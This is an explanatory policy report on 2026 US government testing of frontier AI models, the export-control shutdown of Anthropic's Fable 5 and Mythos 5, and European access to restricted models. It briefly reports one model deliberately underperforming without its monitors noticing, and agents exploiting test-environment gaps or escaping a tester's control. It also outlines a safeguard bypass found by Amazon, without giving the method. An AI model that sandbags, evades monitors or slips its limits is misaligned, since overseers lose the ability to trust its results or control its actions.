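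Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure, but there are no criteria for who qualifies as a partner. Since October, Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier. This closely resembles the programme's arrangement, but may or may not be formally part of it.

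Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including the export controls it used against two Anthropic models ten days later. The order also gives companies no right to enforce it in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge being labelled.

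### How the programme has developed

Some developers shared models before the framework was ready. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini also reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, but doesn't say what officials asked for or whether OpenAI changed its release as a result. So developers can provide early access without a formal programme, at least when they want good relations with the government.

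The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details and it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

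#### The NSA wants every model

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that his remarks did not establish that the testing programme was fully running.

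Kosiba wants more than testing. A June national security directive requires defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA has already used versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

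#### The Commerce Department's centre goes quiet

CAISI used to publish its evaluations, but in June administration officials told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). He argued that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. The results of the centre's joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK AISI did come out later.

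The centre has also lost two directors. One was hired and fired within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST, its parent institute, was still filling in as director. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence.

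Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The White House describes the force's aim as continued American leadership and has not published any role for it in testing. But the appointments, like the choice of the NSA to run the benchmark, give decisions about AI to officials who are used to working in secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

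#### The autumn's voluntary commitments

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. They could give auditors some access to unreleased models, but the Associated Press notes that developers can stop using outside evaluators and can limit what they see. The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

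Guidance that CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October could give the government another source of information about unreleased models. The agencies ask developers to report near-misses and cases in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Such reports would cover behaviour that a benchmark of hacking skill can miss. The guidance applies particularly to unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which government testers would need to use. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their test environment. Government testers need this advice too, since the UK AISI lost control of its agents in July.

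### What can 30 days of testing show?

Thirty days can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. Testers can run many attempts at once, and the UK AISI needed only ten to establish that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After 100 failures, the same calculation gives 3%, and models make some important finds, such as the OpenBSD flaw, less often than that.

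Money and expert staff probably limit the government more than time does. In October, OpenAI spent about $1.2 million searching a single program, the Linux kernel, an amount equal to 12% of CAISSI's yearly budget. The NSA has far more money and many experienced hackers, which is a strong argument for giving it the lead. Even so, OpenAI, whose staff knew Astra well, took 25 days to go from saying it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model to concluding that the model had reached that level. Government testers who get an unfamiliar model for 30 days at most will have to concentrate on a few abilities.

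The benchmark covers hacking ability, so it may be of little use in judging the product the public will use. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would get the same score if tested without safeguards, although the risk from Fable depends on its filters, which the order doesn't mention. A developer can also train a tested model further, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-6 Cyber from Astra, and the order doesn't specify whether the result counts as a new model.

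Hacking ability also does not determine whether an agent will stay within its instructions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. Older methods check only the final result. An agent asked to book a flight may book the right one and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers will notice only if they examine every step. That takes much longer than adding up a score. The score may also be too low, because Astra can deliberately underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

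### What happens when a developer declines?

The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, but the NSA can still label its model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned of this on the day of the signing in a post quoted by Breaking Defense.

The NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model without the developer's help, because it would have nothing to test. It could sign up as a customer after the release, but it would then be testing the model and its safeguards together. To measure what the model itself can do, the NSA would need a version with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

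A developer may still feel that it can't refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the review periods and the partner scheme could become something companies are expected to comply with. The Next Web goes further and calls the combination of secret thresholds and a government preview a de facto gate. The government has ways to penalise refusal because it is a large customer, helps choose the partners and could use export controls. This pressure works on an American company that wants federal contracts, but hardly at all on a foreign one. It can also damage cooperation. The Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses, and Anthropic sued.

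Competition gives developers a reason to decline. If testing delays a release by 30 days, a developer that takes part loses a month to any rival that doesn't. Sacks's claim that the programme delays nobody holds only if the government tests a model while the developer is still doing its own checks. The order allows this, since developers can approach the government about models "under development", but a test of an unfinished model may miss abilities that later training adds. A bill introduced in November would remove the advantage of declining by making NSA reviews mandatory.

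#### Open-weight models are exempt

On 4 August the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The administration argues that these models lower costs, help researchers and let companies use AI without sending sensitive data to a provider.

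The exemption covers open models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. In the exemption's defence, Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models anyway, and the government can test those as soon as they are public. The best open models also trail the frontier by several months, so testing today's closed models gives officials some idea of what open ones will soon be able to do. That helps officials prepare, but it gives an American developer no warning about the particular model it is about to publish.

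Cairncross also argued that regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. He prefers a flexible structure in which government and companies exchange information. Rules that name particular models or test scores would become outdated quickly. The agencies can fix an outdated threshold by updating their benchmark, but they can't make anyone act on the result while the programme is voluntary.

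### Can anyone check secret criteria?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Secrecy prevents models from seeing the tasks in training, which OpenAI worried might explain Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Publishing the tasks could also reveal which systems the NSA considers vulnerable or which attack methods it knows.

Secrecy complicates the testing. If the NSA sends its tasks to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could see them. Running the model on government computers keeps the tasks secret but creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Defense One lists both arrangements as possible meanings of "access", and outsiders don't know which one the framework prefers.

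The case for hiding the threshold and the framework is weaker. Developers need to know early whether a model is likely to be covered, and those outside the process can only guess. If the threshold is too low, testers will waste time on ordinary models, and if it is too high, they will miss dangerous ones. Since the agencies need not publish the list of covered models, outsiders can't detect either mistake even afterwards. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling".

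The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can calculate this figure itself, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to hacking skill, which the NSA's benchmark measures directly. The UK AISI has shown that a government tester can measure hacking skill directly and also publish the scores with a general description of the tests.

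The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, proposes keeping the benchmark classified but letting outsiders with clearance examine it. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody independent can catch errors. It would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with secret material and don't depend on AI developers for funding. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November bill, says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The research centres would largely resolve his concern about clearances, and under the proposal they would advise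 the agencies, which would still make the decision.

Such a check takes time, and there is little to spare if it has to fit into the same 30 days as the test. The research centres could avoid most of that delay by examining the benchmark and the threshold in advance, when no developer is waiting to release a model. They could not check in advance whether the NSA had tested a particular model properly, and that check would also require access to the model.

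## What happened when the US government cut off two AI models in June 2026?

The government also has compulsory powers, and it used one before the voluntary programme was running. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later.

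### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable's safeguards.

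At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a type of letter used to notify a single company that it needs an export licence for a given item. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

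Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the letter didn't mention changing the restrictions on Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials were worried about Fable's filter, because Mythos depends mainly on vetting its users.

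On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both models. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
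|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter filter | The listed US organisations, with others to follow |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) goes further in describing the company's promises. Anthropic promises to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant bypasses, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government tests. The promise about safeguards fills a gap in the June order, whose benchmark measures only how well a model can hack.

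### What was wrong with Fable 5?

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells its models through a cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code showing how to exploit one of them. Because Amazon had little obvious reason to want Fable off the market, its warning is harder to dismiss.

Officials described the problem as grave. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who by then had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, as saying the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*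 reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking ability.

Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small older models.

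The two accounts differ most on how widely the method worked. If it worked for any hacking task, a criminal could have used it on much harder targets than the examples Amazon's researchers happened to try. If it worked only for routine code checks, it gave attackers nothing that other models didn't already offer. Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws were easy to find, but not how the method would have done on harder ones. For that, readers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

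The government's later conduct somewhat supports Anthropic's account. Officials let Fable return after the company trained one better classifier, and a bypass that unlocked everything would probably have needed a bigger fix. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Still, only a filter separates Fable from Mythos, so officials had reason to take even a partial bypass seriously until they knew how far it went.

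The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic reacted. Officials told FOX Business that the company brushed off their first concerns and that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source added that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Both sides may be describing the same call. If Anthropic was told only that its product was dangerous, it would naturally have asked for evidence, and officials in a hurry may have taken the question for a refusal.

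#### The repair

Fable's cautious classifiers block some harmless requests, which creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter therefore receives only harmless or borderline help. Anthropic says Amazon's method got into this margin but no further.

The new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring should detect a hundred attempts more easily than one. The company also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses and invited outside researchers to submit them.

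Developers and governments had no agreed way of judging how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different hacking tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could learn the method

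In June, Anthropic published evidence on the first point, but the officials' strongest claim was about the second. A shared scale would have made it clear what to test, though not which side was right.

### How a rule about nationality became a shutdown

The letter applied only to foreign persons, a term that excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents but includes many other people who live and work in the United States. Anthropic said it could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Neither critics nor defenders of the letter dispute that it led to the shutdown, although officials say Anthropic could have avoided the episode by taking their concerns more seriously.

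Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Many companies build Claude into their own software, so requests reach Anthropic under the company's name, regardless of who typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such customers to work out which of their foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, even indirectly through automated tools. Few customers could have done that in an evening, and mistakes carried penalties, so Anthropic's only safe choice was to shut everyone out.

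Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all of them vetted, so Anthropic could more easily have sorted them by nationality. But Anthropic and its partners employ foreign nationals, a problem the second letter solved by exempting those employees. Until then, the rule kept Mythos from defenders who were using it to find flaws and from some allies, including the UK AISI.

Officials may well have wanted the general shutdown, since they had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down altogether. They couldn't order that directly under export law, because it doesn't govern sales to Americans. But Anthropic could obey their rule about foreigners only by closing the service, which had the same effect.

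The events of 12 June suggest that export controls can work on AI models that run on their developer's computers. Anthropic stopped all use of two products in under seven hours, which no government could do with chips already sold abroad. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This objection is much stronger for open-weight models, and for attempts to exclude only some users of a service by nationality.

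### Is using a model an export?

Export controls normally cover what American companies send abroad. Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
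- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

To apply them to Fable, the department had to treat each use of the model by a foreigner as an export. But a user sends Fable text and gets text back, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that using software on a remote computer is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when the letter arrived.

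The "deemed export" rule raises a similar problem. It treats the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with a model releases neither, because the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself reveal it.

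Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing an ordinary program's source code. A skilled person can sometimes do that from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If laboriously reconstructing source code doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distilling a model should.

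Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer containing a working exploit might itself be an export. This theory fits the actual fear, because the user keeps the exploit. But it covers only dangerous answers, and most people were using Fable for other things. To justify blocking every use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular answers.

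The law most clearly covers the weights themselves. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could have kept some of the researchers needed for the repair away from the model.

The letter's scope is also open to doubt, because section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied to Canadians and Britons as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might use an account opened in Canada. That would support close checks on accounts, and perhaps a wide rule for a short time, but Lutnick didn't make that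 argument in his letter.

#### The bill on remote access

Congress was already considering giving the department this power. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network, including the internet. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

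The bill is some evidence that many legislators thought the Commerce Department lacked the power, but Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. If the bill became law, the old opinions about remote computers would matter much less. The department would still have to show that a given model is an item it may control, and the bill would not settle how dangerous a bypass must be before the government steps in.

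### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and planned to seek an order suspending it in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could never win back what it lost to competitors. Fable had been on sale for only three days, but Legion had made it central to its development work.

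Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the models' answers could count as "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that another federal law protects from some trade restrictions. Anthropic didn't join the case. It thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, possibly because the two were still negotiating.

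Legion dropped the suit after the department withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never decided whether the letter was lawful. Another developer that gets such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and probably the same pressure to comply before challenging it. If the government withdraws an order within weeks, it can end a lawsuit before a court rules against it. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

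### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic was already suing the administration over its designation as a supply-chain risk. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth imposed that label, told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

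Hegseth linked the two disputes when he welcomed the export controls and wrote that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that this history led some people to suspect that officials were targeting the company.

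There is also evidence against that suspicion. The complaint about Fable came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the Commerce Department restored access in less than three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. Anthropic, however, got an order with penalties rather than a request. Officials would attribute the difference to Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate, which Anthropic denies. Hegseth's remark shows hostility at the Pentagon, but the Commerce Department sent the letter, and no public evidence shows that the earlier quarrel caused it.

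The courts have since split over the Pentagon's actions, in two cases that did not concern the export letter. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September, a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in the other case, and Anthropic has asked it to reconsider.

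### The reasons nobody published

Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Sacks's remarks, anonymous officials and Anthropic. Officials could defend some secrecy, since describing the bypass publicly would have helped others use it before Anthropic had blocked it. That reason became much weaker on 1 July, when Fable returned with the new classifier. It never justified withholding the standard officials used to decide that the bypass was serious enough to act on.

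Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about that standard in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities, whether officials had tested them all against one standard, what would persuade the department to lift the rule, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had notified the public and consulted other agencies as section 4817 requires. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy about the bypass was no reason to withhold them from Congress.

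The missing standard matters more because Lutnick described the outcome as an approval. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Section 3 of the June order creates no power to approve models, but for 18 days Fable could not return without the department's consent.

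Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a law with a fair and transparent process. Sacks, who defended the letter, called it a last resort. Neither side, then, presents a surprise letter to one company as the ideal way to handle a dangerous model. Mayer Brown describes an alternative that needs no new law for controls on the models themselves. Once the department knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a control that names them, and every developer could check its own model before launch.

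## Who is left out when access is restricted?

On 26 June, the Commerce Department began to restore access to Mythos 5, but only for a list of US organisations. The list left out foreign banks, which exchange payments with American banks every day.

Suppose a bank in Lisbon and a bank in New York each send payments abroad with a program they wrote themselves. The New York bank uses Mythos 5 to find and repair the flaws in its program. The Lisbon bank has no access to the model, so an intruder with a comparable one gets in and stops all its outgoing payments. The New York bank was expecting $300 million from Lisbon that afternoon to cover its own payments. Its systems are in good order, but it still runs short of cash, and the shortage can spread to other banks as it would after any bank failure. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), adopted on 25 June, makes the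 general point that where some institutions cope worse than others, the weakest one can endanger the whole system.

A few banks without access can account for much of the risk to a shared system. Suppose 20 banks share a payment system, and using a frontier model to search for vulnerabilities cuts a bank's yearly chance of a serious breach from 4% to 1%. If 15 of them have the model and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 30%, and the five banks without it account for more than half of the expected breaches. Giving those five the model would lower the chance of at least one breach to 18%.

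The example exaggerates part of the harm, because most of the software a bank runs comes from other companies. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the Lisbon bank gets the patch too. An excluded bank is exposed mainly through its own code, small local suppliers that also lack access, and mistakes in how it sets up its systems.

### Who got access, and when

Access spread outwards from the United States. Roughly 50 organisations joined Project Glasswing in April. Most of those named were large American technology companies, and one was an American bank, JPMorganChase. According to the ESRB's July note on frontier models, a few other countries then got access, but at first neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its restricted model to anyone in the EU. Some EU institutions later got access, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models in the June cut-off.

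The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that an EU spokesman confirmed this on 10 September and said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months from the model's release to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, which would have begun in the spring, when Mythos Preview was the newest model. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated four to seven months on hacking tasks, a defender who waits that long may lose most of the head start over attackers who use them.

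ENISA's access also doesn't directly help a bank search its own code. In October, European banks and regulators were still frustrated by their limited access to Mythos and worried that US banks would be first to test new models, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. The European Central Bank (ECB) had given the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, until 31 October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, even though many of them had had little chance to try the models they were preparing for.

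British supervisors were asking banks to use frontier AI to find flaws and patch them faster, and one Reuters source thought the banks were doing well. The banks may not have had Mythos, since public models can do some of this work.

### Small banks, hospitals and volunteers

Even a programme open to everyone would leave out many small institutions in practice. The ESRB notes that some costs of defence are fixed, such as licences for security tools, specialist staff and time spent dealing with regulators. If these come to €2 million a year, they take 0.02% of revenue at a bank that earns €10 billion, but 5% at one that earns €40 million. The ESRB suggests that existing industry schemes for sharing security work could include frontier models, so that small banks would not each have to pay the full cost.

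Project Glasswing expanded into health care in June, but many of the partners added then were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Giving suppliers access helps protect hospitals from flaws in the equipment they buy, but not from their own mistakes, such as leaving a device open to anyone on the internet.

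Many volunteer maintainers have received the model's findings but not access to the model. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and sent maintainers the reports. The volunteers got a search they could never have paid for, but they did not decide what to search, and they had to do the repairs. A maintainer with access could at least use the model to check a doubtful report or draft a patch.

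### Dependence on a few foreign companies

European authorities worry at least as much about losing access to frontier AI as about never having had it. A few days after the June cut-off, Christine Lagarde, who heads the ECB and chairs the ESRB, said in Venice that it was a reminder of Europe's deep vulnerability, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) explains that the board raised its rating of the risk of a systemic cyberattack from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

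In its warning, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) says that Europe is exposed to political pressure because leading developers are concentrated outside the EU. The accompanying note compares limits on AI models with existing limits on advanced chips and rare earth minerals, and says that a government could use access as leverage. The ESRB therefore wants timely access to new models for the EU and all its member states. It argues that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would help fragment the EU's single market in finance and make it harder to trade there, especially in large amounts.

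In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, a few powerful states keep the best models for themselves and use them to spy. Within three months, their intelligence services have infiltrated most large EU banks and financial authorities, which notice odd behaviour in their systems but lack the tools to identify it. Payments continue as normal while foreign competitors benefit from stolen plans. The ESRB does not name the states or say how likely the scenario is, but it does say that the leading developers are in the United States and China, so the threat need not come only from adversaries.

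#### Lagarde's speech

In her opening speech at the ESRB's annual conference in Frankfurt on 1 October 2026, Lagarde asked listeners to imagine that almost every financial institution relied on a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its systems (quoted in Bentzien, 2026, *EZB/Lagarde*). Losing access could then be a massive threat to financial stability, she said. She argued that Europe should build its own AI so that no one elsewhere could switch off tools essential to its resilience.

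She noted that the June cut-off was abrupt for European users and that, even after Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 remained limited to organisations that the US government had vetted. She also acknowledged that the episode caused no visible disruption to the financial system. But Fable had been on the market for only three days, too short a time for any bank to come to rely on it, so the episode is little help in judging how serious a later cut-off would be.

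Lagarde's two examples, trading and searching for security weaknesses, carry different risks. A bank that loses its tool for finding weaknesses for 18 days is as secure on the first day as it was before, and falls behind only gradually. A bank that loses a model running part of its trading must switch to something else at once. Few firms are in that position yet. According to figures from the same speech, reported by The Brussels Times, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a survey let AI make investment recommendations or trades with some autonomy. The danger Lagarde describes would require much deeper dependence on AI than these figures show.

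Addressing one of Europe's two complaints makes the other worse. If more European banks get access to American models, fewer are left out, but more would suffer from the next cut-off.

European regulators may soon supervise the developers directly. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience, lets them oversee technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. Last year they named 19 such suppliers, including Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, but no company that specialises in AI. Capital's *Uniunea Europeană ar putea introduce supravegherea financiară pentru OpenAI și Anthropic* reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December said they expected OpenAI, Anthropic or similar companies to join the list, but gave no date. Supervision could reduce the risk of ordinary failures, such as the Microsoft outage in November that lasted about 24 hours, but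 it couldn't stop the US government from ordering another cut-off.

### The case for a small circle

The ESRB's warning contains a good argument against giving many more organisations access. The ESRB expects attackers to get comparable models eventually, and lists leaks and theft among the likely ways. Each new user adds to that risk, and the users with most to gain are often the least able to protect their accounts. If 200 well-defended organisations each had a 1% chance per year of an intruder misusing their access, there would be two cases a year on average. Adding 100 small banks with a 3% chance each would more than double the average, to five.

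Checking applicants also takes time. The ECB directly supervises about 110 large banks, and the euro area has roughly 2,000 smaller ones. A team that could vet 20 banks a week would finish the large banks in less than six weeks but need nearly two years for the smaller ones. By then, open-weight models would probably have overtaken the restricted model.

These arguments support choosing members by how many others depend on their code and how well they can guard their access, but not by nationality. A company that writes software for hundreds of small banks should come before any one of those banks. The Lisbon bank's supplier may be just as careful as an American one. It is also hard to see why checking a single public agency like ENISA should take three months, and the delay probably had more to do with export policy and negotiation than with vetting.

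### What can those left out do?

#### Test and search together

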